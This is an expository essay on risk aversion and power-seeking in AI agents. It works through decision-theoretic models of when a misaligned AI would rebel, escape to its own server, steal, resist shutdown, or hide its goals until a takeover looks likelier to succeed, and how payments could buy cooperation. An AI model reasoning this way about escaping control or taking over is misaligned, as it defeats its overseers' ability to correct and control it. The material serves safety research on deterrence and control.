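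The same happens with any number of sums. An increasing function must give the lowest value to the smallest sum, the next lowest to the next smallest, and so on, so each orbit contains exactly one increasing function. Swapping the values of any two different sums breaks this order.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires every reassignment to be an allowed utility function, and here only the original is allowed. The copies condition, which compares sets of options, doesn't help because it relies on the same reassignments. That leaves one utility function to count, and the agent with it either takes the gamble or doesn't.

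### Comparing gambles without knowing the utility function

We can look for choices that would be the same under every utility function in a class, instead of counting the versions of one function. Economists do this with stochastic dominance. It is useful because nobody can observe utility directly, as HET Website's *Riskiness* points out, whereas the sums and probabilities in a gamble are often known. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* traces uses of the idea back to 1932, but economists developed it mainly from 1969 onwards.

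One gamble first-order dominates another if, for every sum x, it gives at least as high a chance of ending up with x or more. For example, a 60% chance of $100 first-order dominates a 50% chance of $90. Every agent with increasing utility likes the dominating gamble at least as much as the other. This is because, if we list each gamble's results from worst to best and give each result a length equal to its probability, the dominating gamble pays at least as much at every point.

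Second-order dominance covers agents whose utility is concave as well as increasing. A gamble's average shortfall is how far it falls below a target sum on average, counting zero whenever it reaches the target. One gamble second-order dominates another if its average shortfall is no larger than the other's for any target. Hadar and Russell (1969), in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, and Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, independently found conditions of this kind, under which every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser prefers one gamble to another.

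A coin flip between $100 and nothing falls short of a $50 target by $25 on average, while a sure $50 meets it. Both fall short of a $100 target by $50 on average. The sure $50 has a smaller or equal average shortfall at every other target too, so it dominates the flip. A sure $40 doesn't dominate the flip, because it does better at some targets and worse at others. It meets a $40 target, which the flip misses by $20 on average, but it falls $60 short of a $100 target, compared with $50 on average for the flip. Some risk-averse agents therefore take the $40 and others take the flip.

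Rothschild and Stiglitz compared gambles with the same average and showed that three ways of saying that one is riskier are equivalent:

- every agent with concave utility likes it no better;
- it has the same distribution as the other gamble with noise added, where the noise averages zero whatever the other gamble pays;
- we can get from the other gamble to it, as closely as we like, by repeatedly moving probability from the middle towards both ends without changing the average.

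Leshno, Levy and Spector's (1997) comment on *Increasing Risk* corrected an error in the step that builds the third description and found that all the conclusions still hold. Abe's *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (2024) gives a simpler construction for gambles with finitely many outcomes.

Variance, the usual statistical measure of spread, gives a different ranking. An 80% chance of $25, and otherwise nothing, averages $20. A 10% chance of $110, and otherwise $10, has the same average but nine times the variance. Yet an agent that has no use for more than $10 prefers the second gamble, because it always provides at least $10. We therefore can't conclude that a risk-averse agent will turn down a bid for power just because the results vary widely, since how bad the bad results are matters more.

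### Three cases

Suppose a bid for power succeeds with probability p, leaving the agent with W, and otherwise fails, leaving it with f. The agent can instead keep a safe amount c, which is less than W.

If f is at least c, the bid can't leave the agent with less than c, so it first-order stochastically dominates the safe option and every agent with increasing utility accepts it.

If the bid's average, pW + (1 − p)f, is below c, every agent with increasing concave utility refuses. By Jensen's inequality, which Crawford (1991) proves in the lecture notes *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, such an agent's expected utility from a gamble is at most the utility of the gamble's average, which here is less than the utility of c. An agent whose utility is not concave may accept such a bid. For example, an agent with utility w² gets an expected utility of 0.3 × 100² = 3,000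 from a 30% chance of $100 and only 40² = 1,600 from a sure $40, so it gambles although the average is only $30.

If f is below c and the average is above c, the choice depends on the curvature of the agent's utility function. A risk-neutral agent accepts because the average is higher than c. An agent whose utility stops rising at c refuses, because success is worth no more to it than the safe amount and failure is worth less. The table shows all three cases for a safe $40 and a prize of $100.

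| Failure leaves | Chance of success | Average of the bid | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | any above 0 | above $40 | every agent that prefers more to less |
| $0 | 0.3 | $30 | no agent with concave utility |
| $0 | 0.5 | $50 | risk-neutral agents, and those that are only mildly risk-averse |

If the average equals c exactly, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent and an agent with strictly concave utility refuses.

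### The break-even probability

When curvature decides, we can calculate the chance of success at which the agent is indifferent. At this break-even probability, p × u(W) + (1 − p) × u(f) = u(c), and solving for p gives

p* = (u(c) − u(f)) / (u(W) − u(f))

The agent accepts if its chance of success is above p* and refuses if it is below. With f = 0, c = $40 and W = $100, p* is 0.4 for a risk-neutral agent and 6.32/10, or about 0.63, for an agent with square-root utility. Adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change p*.

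An AI system considering seizing control of the world's resources could gain far more than it could have safely. The next table gives the break-even probability for three utility functions, assuming failure leaves the system with nothing.

| Utility | c is a millionth of W | c is a hundredth of W | c is half of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (risk-neutral) | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| w^0.5 (square root) | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
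| w^0.1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

An agent with square-root utility is risk-averse, yet if c is a millionth of W it will accept a bid with a 0.2% chance of success. For the same c and W, an agent with utility w^0.1 refuses any bid with less than a one-in-four chance. Whether a risk-averse agent refuses therefore depends on how risk-averse it is in resources over the whole range from its present position to the prize.

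A larger prize also lowers the break-even probability for all three functions. If W is a billion times larger and c stays the same, the figure for w^0.1 falls from 0.25 to about 0.03. These functions have no upper limit, so for any chance of success above zero, a large enough prize makes the bid worthwhile.

### More and less risk-averse agents

Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, introduced −u″(w)/u′(w) as a measure of how risk-averse an agent is at wealth w. It is the rate at which the slope of the utility function falls, divided by the slope. Dividing by the slope matters because, as Crawford notes, u″ alone would change if we merely multiplied the utility function by a constant. The measure is 0.5/w for square-root utility and 0.9/w for w^0.1.

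Crawford lists four equivalent conditions under which agent A is at least as risk-averse as agent B:

1. A's utility function is an increasing concave function of B's.
2. A's coefficient is at least as large as B's at every level of wealth.
3. For every gamble, the sure sum that A considers equally good is no larger than the one B considers equally good.
4. If both have concave utility and divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one with a higher average return, A never puts more into the risky one.

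The third condition implies that whenever A accepts a gamble over a sure sum, so does B. To check this for a bid for power, we can rescale both utility functions so that f is worth 0 and W is worth 1. Each agent's break-even probability is then its utility for c. A's utility is a concave function of B's that takes 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so it can't fall below the straight line between these points. A's utility for c is therefore at least as high as B's, and so is its break-even probability.

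Many pairs of agents can't be ranked like this. Suppose one agent has square-root utility and the other has a coefficient of absolute risk aversion of 0.01 at every level of wealth. The square-root agent is more risk-averse below $50 and less risk-averse above it. To give up a safe $10 for a chance of $20, the square-root agent needs a probability of winning of at least 0.71, and the other needs at least 0.52. To give up a safe $1,000 for a chance of $10,000, the square-root agent needs at least 0.32, and the other needs more than 0.999. An agent's choices on small bets are therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a bid for power, unless we know the form of its utility function.

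Crawford adds that the equivalence can also fail if the agent's initial wealth is uncertain.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

An agent whose coefficient is the same at every level of wealth has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, recommend that AI companies try to train systems to approximate it. The utility function is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

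where α is the coefficient and w is in dollars. Utility is 0 at $0 and approaches 1 as wealth grows, but never reaches it.

Because of this ceiling, no prize is large enough to outweigh every risk. If W is very large, u(W) is almost 1, and the break-even probability is

p* = 1 − exp(−α(c − f))

Whether the agent refuses depends on how much it would lose by failing, c − f, and hardly at all on W, the payoff from success. With α = 0.01 and $70 to lose, p*, the lowest probability of success the agent will accept, is just above 0.5. The agent therefore prefers a sure $70 to a coin flip between nothing and any fortune, however large.

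CARA agents also don't become more willing to gamble as they get richer. Suppose an agent can add $40 to its wealth for sure or toss a coin for $100. With square-root utility, it takes the $40 if it starts with nothing, but tosses the coin if it already has $1,000. With CARA utility and α = 0.01, it takes the $40 at any level of wealth. Existing wealth w₀ multiplies exp(−αw) by the same factor, exp(−αw₀), for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. Thornley and MacAskill note that this makes CARA a poor description of people but a good target for training, since an AI that accumulates payments doesn't become more willing to rebel.

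Repeating independent gambles doesn't make a CARA agent more willing to accept them either. Thornley and MacAskill describe an argument that many risk-averse agents would start to act risk-neutrally if they expected to face the same choice many times, or if many copies of them faced it, because good and bad luck would largely cancel out. But suppose a CARA agent with α = 0.01 can toss a coin to win $150 or lose $100. At wealth w, its utility falls short of its upper bound by exp(−αw). One toss multiplies the expected shortfall by 0.5 × exp(−1.5) + 0.5 × exp(1), or about 1.47. Ten tosses multiply it by about 47, so the agent refuses both the single toss and the series, and accepting the series would lower its expected utility more.

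### How much would an AI need to be paid?

Thornley and MacAskill use the CARA function to work out what it would cost to keep a misaligned AI from rebelling. In their example, the AI thinks rebelling has a 50% chance of getting it an arbitrarily large amount of money and a 50% chance of leaving it with $0. People offer to pay it x if it cooperates, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep their promise, and it gets $0 if they don't.

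Since u(0) = 0 and u(W) is almost 1, rebellion has an expected utility of about 0.5. Cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − exp(−αx)). The AI therefore cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − exp(−αx)) > 0.5

exp(−αx) < 0.01/0.51

x > (1/α) × ln(51) ≈ 3.932/α

With α = 0.01, the payment has to exceed $393.18, which Thornley and MacAskill give as about $394. With α = 0.000001, the threshold is 10,000 times as large, about $3.93 million. Their figure of $3.94 million comes from multiplying the rounded $394 by 10,000.

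If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, a one-off payment of $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day, and one of $3.94 million to about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying many times the minimum, in case people have misjudged the AI's risk aversion, its trust in them or its confidence that a rebellion would succeed.

The smallest payment that prevents a rebellion depends heavily on the shape of the utility function. The next table shows this payment for different levels of trust when the rebellion has a 50% chance of success.

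| Chance the AI puts on receiving the payment | Risk-neutral | Square root | w^0.1 | CARA, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 98% of W | 96% of W | 82% of W | $393 |
| 0.6 | 83% of W | 69% of W | 16% of W | $179 |
| 0.9 | 56% of W | 31% of W | 0.3% of W | $81 |
| 1 | 50% of W | 25% of W | 0.1% of W | $69 |

If W is the whole universe, even 0.1% of it is far more than people could pay, so only the last column makes a deal practical. The deal works there because the agent's utility has a ceiling and gets close to it at sums people can afford. A CARA agent with α = 10^-15 also has a ceiling, but at a 51% chance of payment it would ask for nearly $4 quadrillion, far more than the world economy produces in a year.

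A very high α makes deals cheaper but also makes the agent more inclined towards small thefts that are certain to succeed. This is one reason Thornley and MacAskill don't recommend making AI systems as risk-averse as possible.

The two agents in the example also behave very differently with small sums. The one with α = 0.000001 is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. The gamble averages $1,000.50, so the agent would give up only about 50 cents to avoid the risk. Pratt calls this amount the risk premium. For small risks, it is about half the variance times α, which also gives about 50 cents here because the variance is about a million. Yet this agent prefers a sure $700,000 to a coin flip between nothing and the universe.

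Rabin (1997), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that an expected-utility maximiser that is even slightly cautious about modest bets must be absurdly cautious about large ones. Rabin took this as a reason to doubt that expected utility explains people's caution about modest bets. Thornley and MacAskill want AIs to have this extreme caution at high stakes, and they see no reason why an AI's attitude to risk should seem sensible to us. But Rabin's result holds only for agents that maximise expected utility, so a trained system that is cautious with small sums need not follow the same utility function when the stakes are enormous.

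Pratt compares a gamble to a sure sum, but both options in this example are uncertain. The three cases still apply with small changes. Let q be the chance of receiving the payment. Suppose the payment is smaller than W, and that failure and non-payment both leave the AI with nothing.

- If p is at least q, every agent with increasing utility rebels, because rebellion offers at least as good a chance of a larger prize.
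- If q × x is larger than p × W, every agent with concave utility cooperates.
- If q is larger than p but q × x is smaller than p × W, curvature decides, as it does in the $394 example.

Here too, if one agent cooperates, so does every agent that is more risk-averse. Moss, in *AEB 6182 Lecture IX*, gives the general test for two uncertain options, which measures each result by the less risk-averse agent's utility instead of in dollars and then applies second-order dominance. In this example, the test reduces to whether the less risk-averse agent cooperates. An offer of $394 at these odds is therefore enough to get every agent whose coefficient is at least 0.01 at all levels of wealth to cooperate, whether or not its utility has the CARA form.

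### Nothing to lose and near-certain success

Risk aversion makes no difference to an agent with nothing to lose. If f = c, the numerator of the break-even probability is zero, so the agent accepts any bid with a chance of success above zero, however concave its utility. Thornley and MacAskill think this is roughly the position of a misaligned AI today. If it openly started to make paperclips, people would quickly modify it or shut it down, so it would lose little from a failed rebellion unless it also forfeited a payment.

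The table shows how the break-even probability falls as failure becomes less costly. The AI is certain to get the safe amount of $394, and W is a million times larger.

| Failure leaves the agent with | Risk-neutral | Square root | w^0.1 | CARA, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| a quarter of c | 0.00000075 | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| half of c | 0.0000005 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
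| nine tenths of c | 0.0000001 | 0.00005 | 0.004 | 0.33 |
| all of c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with utility w^0.1 loses most of its caution once failure would leave it with a quarter of the safe amount. This function is extremely steep near zero, so nearly all of the agent's caution comes from the risk of ending up with nothing. The CARA agent stays cautious at higher failure payoffs.

A payment scheme can therefore deter an AI only through what the AI would forfeit if its rebellion failed, such as future wages or savings that people could confiscate. Money it could keep after a failed rebellion adds the same amount to both c and f, so it doesn't change a CARA agent's choice and makes an agent with square-root utility more willing to gamble.

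Risk aversion also stops mattering as p approaches 1. The break-even probability is always below 1, because W is worth more than c, so an agent that is certain of success accepts. With α = 0.01 and a guaranteed $800, the agent refuses unless its chance of success is above about 99.97%. But if it thinks it has only a 95% chance of being paid, its break-even probability stays below 0.95, however large the payment or α. An AI that is 96% sure of success and 95% sure of payment therefore rebels whatever its attitude to risk.

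Thornley and MacAskill accept that their scheme fails for AI systems powerful enough to be nearly certain that a rebellion would succeed. They expect weaker systems, or the same systems earlier in training, to come first and to be less confident. Such a system would have to consider that its training run might fail, that an apparent opportunity might be a test, or that monitors might be watching. In this argument the AI chooses between a payment and rebelling now, but an AI that can conceal its goals may compare the payment with rebelling later, when its chances are better.

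## When does risk aversion make an agent seek more power?

Risk aversion makes an agent seek more power when having power is less risky than going without it. Control over resources can protect an agent from failure, lost income or interference, and a risk-averse agent values that protection more than a risk-neutral one does. But when trying to gain power is the riskier option, risk aversion discourages the attempt.

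### Capped goals

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it ends up with at least 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that it ends up with at least 100. Making 100 paperclips takes very little wire, but the agent still gains from any resource that raises this probability from 0.999 to 0.9999.

Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and keeps recounting them has the same incentive. In his thesis, Turner gives the more extreme example of a superintelligent theorem prover that turns the Earth into computing hardware to be as sure as possible of proving one conjecture.

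Say the agent has one paperclip machine, which works with probability 0.999, and can build backups. Each backup has a 90% chance of working if everything before it has failed. The first raises the agent's chance of success to 0.9999 and the second to 0.99999. Each adds a tenth as much as the one before, but the gain never reaches zero, so if the agent loses nothing by building backups, it never stops building them.

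A penalty on using resources or effort removes this incentive. If each backup reduces utility by 0.0001, the agent builds the first, which adds 0.0009, but not the second, which adds 0.00009. Attainable utility preservation, Turner's method for avoiding side effects, uses a related penalty on changes to how well the agent could pursue other goals.

The cost has to cover everything the agent sets in motion. Suppose the agent can write a program, at a cost of 0.0001, that keeps building backups at no further cost. It would gain almost 0.001 in total, so it writes the program. Armstrong's argument that a satisficer may hand its task to a maximiser applies here too.

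This agent is not risk-averse in the usual sense, because its utility function jumps at 100 and so isn't concave. If it were sure of 99 paperclips, it would risk them all for any chance of 100. If its utility instead rose by one for each paperclip up to 100 and then stayed flat, the function would be concave. The agent would still want the first backup, which adds 0.09 to the expected number of paperclips if a failure would leave it with none.

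A risk-neutral agent that wants as many paperclips as possible gains the same 0.09 from the backup, but if it could use the same materials to run the first machine for longer and make 10 more paperclips, it would do that instead. The capped agent has no use for the extra 10, so it builds the backup, putting the resources into security rather than growth.

A capped agent also avoids risky ways of getting resources. If seizing the backup machine carries a risk r that people shut the agent down before it makes anything, its chance of success is (1 − r) × 0.9999. This is higher than 0.999 only if r is below about 0.0009.

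### Saving against uncertain income

People often save more when their future income is uncertain. *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1989) separates this response from risk aversion. Kimball calls the tendency to prepare for uncertainty, rather than avoid it, "prudence", and measures it by −u‴/u″, just as Pratt measures risk aversion by −u″/u′.

For an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), both measures equal α, and we can calculate its saving exactly. Suppose it receives m dollars in the first period and m + ε in the second, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ². It saves s at no interest and values the two periods equally. It chooses s to maximise

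u(m − s) + E[u(m + s + ε)], where u(c) = 1 − exp(−αc)

At the best level of saving, a dollar is worth as much in the first period as it is on average in the second:

exp(−α(m − s)) = exp(−α(m + s)) × E[exp(−αε)]

For a normal distribution, E[exp(−αε)] = exp(α²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

−αm + αs = −αm − αs + α²σ²/2

s = ασ²/4

With α = 0.01 and a standard deviation of $100, the variance is 10,000 and the agent saves 0.01 × 10,000/4 = $25. If its income were certain, it would save nothing, because the two periods would be identical.

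Kimball's precautionary premium also explains this saving. The premium is the sure loss of income that would affect saving as much as the risk does. For small risks, it is about half the variance times prudence, and here it is $50. An agent that expected $50 less in the second period would save $25 of its first-period income to even out the two periods. The amount depends slightly on the income risk being normally distributed. If the risk were a coin toss for $100 more or less, the agent would save about $22.

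Like existing wealth, independent background risk doesn't change which gambles a CARA agent accepts, including gambles for power, but it can make the agent save more because the risk affects only the second period. In the $25 example, before the agent adjusts its saving, the risk makes an extra second-period dollar worth exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as much to the agent as an extra first-period dollar.

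Other utility functions can give a stronger motive to save. With square-root utility, prudence is 1.5/w and risk aversion is 0.5/w. *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities* proves that this motive is stronger than risk aversion whenever absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises, even in a model that separates an agent's attitude to risk from its willingness to shift consumption over time.

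Risk aversion without prudence doesn't make an agent save more when it faces a risk that averages zero. For example, an agent with utility 100c − c², where c is consumption, is risk-averse, but the value it places on an extra dollar falls at a constant rate as c rises. The risk therefore leaves the average value of an extra dollar unchanged, so the agent saves the same amount.

*Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?* (Ventura and Horioka, 2025) shows that such an agent does save more when the only risk is of a loss. In the paper's example, the agent receives 20 now, has an even chance of receiving either 20 or nothing next period, and saves 5. But it would also save 5 if it were certain to receive the average, 10, so the saving here comes entirely from the lower expected income.

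They also give an example where the agent faces a risk that averages zero and buys more of a safe asset. It pays for this by selling a claim on its income in the good state, so its first-period spending and total saving don't change. Together, these trades insure the agent, and insurance can replace saving if someone is willing to sell it.

The precautionary motive for saving seems to be important in people, though economists disagree on its size. Ventura and Horioka cite an estimate that saving against income risk makes up 56% of household saving in the United States.

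### Small and nearly certain gains

A very risk-averse agent may steal a small sum rather than cooperate for a larger promised payment if the theft is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their promise. In an example from *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The table gives the expected utility of each option for several CARA agents, assuming that a failed theft or a broken promise leaves the agent with nothing.

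| α | Steal $10 | Cooperate | Choice | Theft that would tempt the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0000099 | 0.00020 | cooperate | above $203 |
| 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.500 | cooperate | above $70 |
| 0.1 | 0.626 | 0.510 | steal | above $7.24 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.510 | steal | above $0.72 |

The agent switches from cooperating to stealing when α rises above about 0.072. At α = 1, $10 already gives it almost all the utility it could ever have, so it is effectively choosing between a 99% chance of that utility from stealing and a 51% chance from cooperating. Offering more money doesn't help, since even a 51% chance of the whole universe has an expected utility of only 0.51. To get the agent to cooperate, people would have to make their promise more credible or the theft less likely to succeed.

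People could also confiscate the agent's savings if they catch it stealing. If the agent with α = 1 has as little as $4 to lose, it cooperates, because the 1% chance of losing that money outweighs the benefit of raising its chance of a gain from 51% to 99%. Its extreme risk aversion makes small thefts attractive, but also makes small penalties effective as long as the agent owns something.

### Removing threats

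An agent can also use power as insurance. Suppose it has $400 and faces a 10% chance of losing all of it. A risk-neutral agent would pay up to $40 to remove the threat, while a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would pay up to $185. The agent might spend the money on guards, hidden backups or influence over whoever poses the threat.

A risk-averse agent may even accept a lower average income for more independence. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of receiving $1,000 if it stays under human control, and a 95% chance of keeping $300 if it escapes to its own server. Otherwise it gets nothing. Staying pays $500 on average and escaping pays $285, so a risk-neutral AI stays. The CARA agent escapes, because its expected utility is 0.90 if it leaves and 0.50 if it stays.

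Whether a takeover can work as insurance depends on how risky cooperation is. For a CARA agent with α = 0.01 and a safe $394, a takeover with an unlimited prize breaks even at a success probability of about 0.98. If there is a 50% chance that people will take the $394 away, the break-even probability falls to 0.49. Threatening a cooperating agent therefore makes a takeover more attractive to it.

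An agent doesn't have to be risk-averse to respond to threats in this way. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that people may shut down. The AI does better by confronting them if it gives enough weight to the future and if it would lose little by confronting them relative to the risk of shutdown. A short-sighted AI doesn't confront them even when that risk is considerable, because it won't sacrifice present reward. An aligned AI doesn't either, because it would lose more utility by betraying people than it could gain.

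Shulman (2010) expects risk aversion to reduce conflict overall. The paper, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it, because a lower chance of success gives it less reason to prefer conflict to cooperation. Shulman's proposals include building systems with resource demands that people can easily meet.

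Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, adds that risk aversion in resources is convergent, meaning that very different utility functions lead to it, with a narrow class of exceptions. He argues that a risk-averse agent would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it thought it was very likely to win a conflict. This is compatible with the insurance cases because the offer has to be credible, and an agent that expects people to break their promises or shut it down has no safe option.

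A risk-averse agent might also seek power to prevent disasters. Thornley and MacAskill's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, with CARA utility (α = 0.01) over the number of blue minus the number of red. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. If a takeover could prevent such disasters, we might expect the AI to attempt one.

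One argument is that risk aversion usually wouldn't make an agent seek more power. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster that creates 2,000 red paperclips, and a successful rebellion would prevent it. Rebellion succeeds half the time, so it cuts the chance of disaster to 10%. Cooperation leaves the chance at 20%, but gives the AI a 51% chance of being able to buy 394 blue paperclips, whether or not the disaster happens. This leaves a 9.8% chance of a disaster without any payment to offset it. Each extra 100 blue paperclips divides the disaster's weight by about 2.7, so 394 of them remove 98% of it. The AI therefore cooperates, but only by a narrow margin.

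The conclusion holds only if the AI can still use the payment in a disaster. If the disaster also wiped out whatever the AI had bought, the AI would rebel, because its chance of the full loss would be 20% if it cooperated and 10% if it rebelled. For the AI to cooperate in this example, its chance of receiving and using the payment during a disaster has to be higher than its chance of a successful takeover.

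Thornley and MacAskill also describe a more dangerous version. An AI that cares only about human welfare and is risk-averse about it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse future. They advise against combining CARA with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

An AI might also seek to take over because doing so could make the future more predictable. If people stay in control, the number of paperclips the world eventually contains depends partly on human decisions that the AI can't foresee. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that this barely changes the offer needed to secure the AI's cooperation. If a successful rebellion would create 1,000 paperclips, the uncertainty adds only 0.23 paperclips to an offer of about 393, because a failed rebellion would leave the AI facing the same uncertainty.

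They assume that cooperation and failed rebellion leave the future equally uncertain, and the result of their example is sensitive to this assumption. If cooperation adds independent, normally distributed uncertainty with a standard deviation of 21 paperclips, no payment is large enough to secure cooperation at 51% trust. At 90% trust, the standard deviation would have to be about 180 to rule out cooperation at any payment.

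### Which kinds of power-seeking increase

A risk-averse agent gives resources more weight in bad outcomes and less in good ones. It therefore does more of the power-seeking that protects against bad outcomes and less of the kind that risks a bad outcome for a chance at a very good one. The table compares a risk-neutral agent with a CARA agent with α = 0.01.

| Choice | Risk-neutral | CARA | Effect of risk aversion |
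|---|---|---|---|
| Extra saving against an income risk with a standard deviation of $100 | $0 | $25 | more |
| 99% chance of stealing $100, or 51% chance of a $394 payment | cooperates | steals | more |
| Most it will pay to remove a 10% risk of losing $400 | $40 | $185 | more |
| Chance of success needed to give up a safe $394 for a million times as much | 0.000001 | 0.98 | less |
| Amount it invests in a risky asset | everything | $125 | less |

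The risky asset in the last row returns 5 percentage points more than a safe one on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If returns are normally distributed, a CARA agent invests the average extra return divided by the product of α and the variance, or 0.05/(0.01 × 0.04) = $125, regardless of its wealth. Thornley and MacAskill conclude that such an AI would find it all but impossible to take over gradually by growing its wealth. This limit applies only to growth through risky investment, since the AI could still earn interest on a safe asset.

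## Does a count over goals predict what a trained model will do?

A count over goals predicts a trained model's behaviour only if training is roughly as likely to produce one version of a goal as another. The argument from the theorems to a trained model runs as follows:

1. The outcomes that require power contain n copies of the outcomes that don't.
2. The model chooses by a retargetable rule, so at least n times as many reassignments of value favour power as oppose it.
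3. Training is about as likely to give the model one of these reassignments as any other.
4. The model will therefore probably seek power.

The theorems connect the first two claims. The count provides no evidence for the third, which is about training. Suppose 99 versions of a goal lead to power for every harmless one. The table shows how the model's chance of ending up with the harmless version depends on how much training favours it over each of the others.

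| How many times likelier training makes the harmless version | Chance that the model has it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 9,900 | 99% |

Training would more than offset a factor of 9,900 if it halved the relative probability of each harmful version fourteen times. The count therefore matters most where training provides little information about how the model should behave, for example in situations unlike any in training.

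### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad objects that the theorems show only that many agents will want some power. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe needs the stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. As an analogy, he says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

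The 2021 theorems show that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown and keep their options open. Thorstad thinks this result belongs later in the argument. It answers the objection that we could simply switch off an agent that was trying to disempower us, but it gives no reason to think that an agent would try. The theorems also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent that wants to save the whales would also want.

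Turner could reply that the general counting theorem isn't limited to shutdown. It compares any two sets of outcomes, so one set can be the outcomes an agent can reach only by disempowering people. The theorem applies if this set contains many copies of the other, but someone has to show that it contains them.

Thorstad reports that Gallow doubts a count over goals predicts what a trained model will do. Disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent that wanted a trading partner or an audience would lose every outcome that involves one. If the agent leaves people alone, it may also be able to remove them later, but it can't bring them back after wiping them out. It could lose these options if people are likely to shut it down in the meantime, so whether disempowering them closes off options depends on how much of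 a threat they are.

Gallow also distinguishes a bias towards keeping options open from a bias towards maximizing the chance that they stay open. An agent with only the first bias might avoid an action that would end its choices, yet see no reason to eliminate everyone who might one day interfere.

One agent's power doesn't have to reduce another's. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza. The members all want the same toppings, but each would go along with any suggestion. Each of them can bring about any order, so each has complete power in his sense. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. That probably describes people and a badly misaligned AI system, but it is an extra premise that the counting theorems don't provide.

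### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that adding harmless states can reverse the count. He starts from an environment used by Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. In the long run it can stay in one state on the left, in either of two on the right, or in the shutdown state. Turner and Tadepalli prove that for at least three quarters of the versions of any reward function, an agent that maximises its average reward does best to avoid shutdown.

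Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. Once there, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

The agent can keep visiting four states across the two rooms, including one on the left where it can't stay put. If Dreamland has 40 states, it contains ten copies of everything the agent could do in the rooms in the long run, so at least ten times as many versions of the reward function favour Dreamland as favour the rooms. By the same reasoning that led us to expect agents to avoid shutdown, we should now expect them to go to Dreamland.

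Turner could accept this conclusion, but then designers could easily remove the danger by giving every AI system a Dreamland. He could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but thinks Turner would have to give up the counting argument to use it. If 40 dull states count as one, we can't predict what an agent will do by counting states.

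The second answer seems better to me than that, because the counting theorem can accommodate it. The theorem requires every reassignment it uses to be an allowed utility function. If no goal the agent could have assigns different values to counting one sheep and counting another, reassignments that do so aren't allowed. Dreamland then counts as a single state, and the original result for shutdown holds again.

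But the same test applies to the outcomes that require power. A goal about paperclips may treat a billion futures with the same number of paperclips as equally good, so those futures aren't a billion separate reasons to expect power-seeking. To know n, we need to know which differences between futures the model's goals could depend on. The model and its training determine this, so we can't find it by counting states of the world.

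### Could the model easily have had other values?

The third and most direct objection is that an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3, each of the two main states in the left room at 2, and each of those in the right room at 1. It prefers to shut down. If we swapped the values of shutdown and one of the states on the right, it would prefer the right room, but Thorstad calls facts about the swapped values "motivationally inert".

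He thinks the theorems must therefore be about luck, meaning that an agent that wants to shut down could easily have ended up with different values, and that if we train many such agents, many of them will. He replies with an example in which he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values gives a person who likes robbing old ladies, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of ways to reassign the values that favour crime, but it barely changes the chance that he would have turned out a criminal.

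Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related complaint about "designer neutrality". The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make.

A defender of the theorems can grant all this and still find the count useful. It shows that very few versions of a goal are harmless, so designers can't rely on an unguided process to find one. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. The disagreement is then about how much training guides the process toward a harmless version.

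Thorstad's robbery example is least helpful on this point. A person's attitude to robbery comes from genes, upbringing and long experience of other people, all of which bear on robbery. Training may bear much less on what a model should do the first time it could safely ignore its operators. Thorstad expects that an intelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Even if that conclusion is easy to reach, the agent would also have to care about it.

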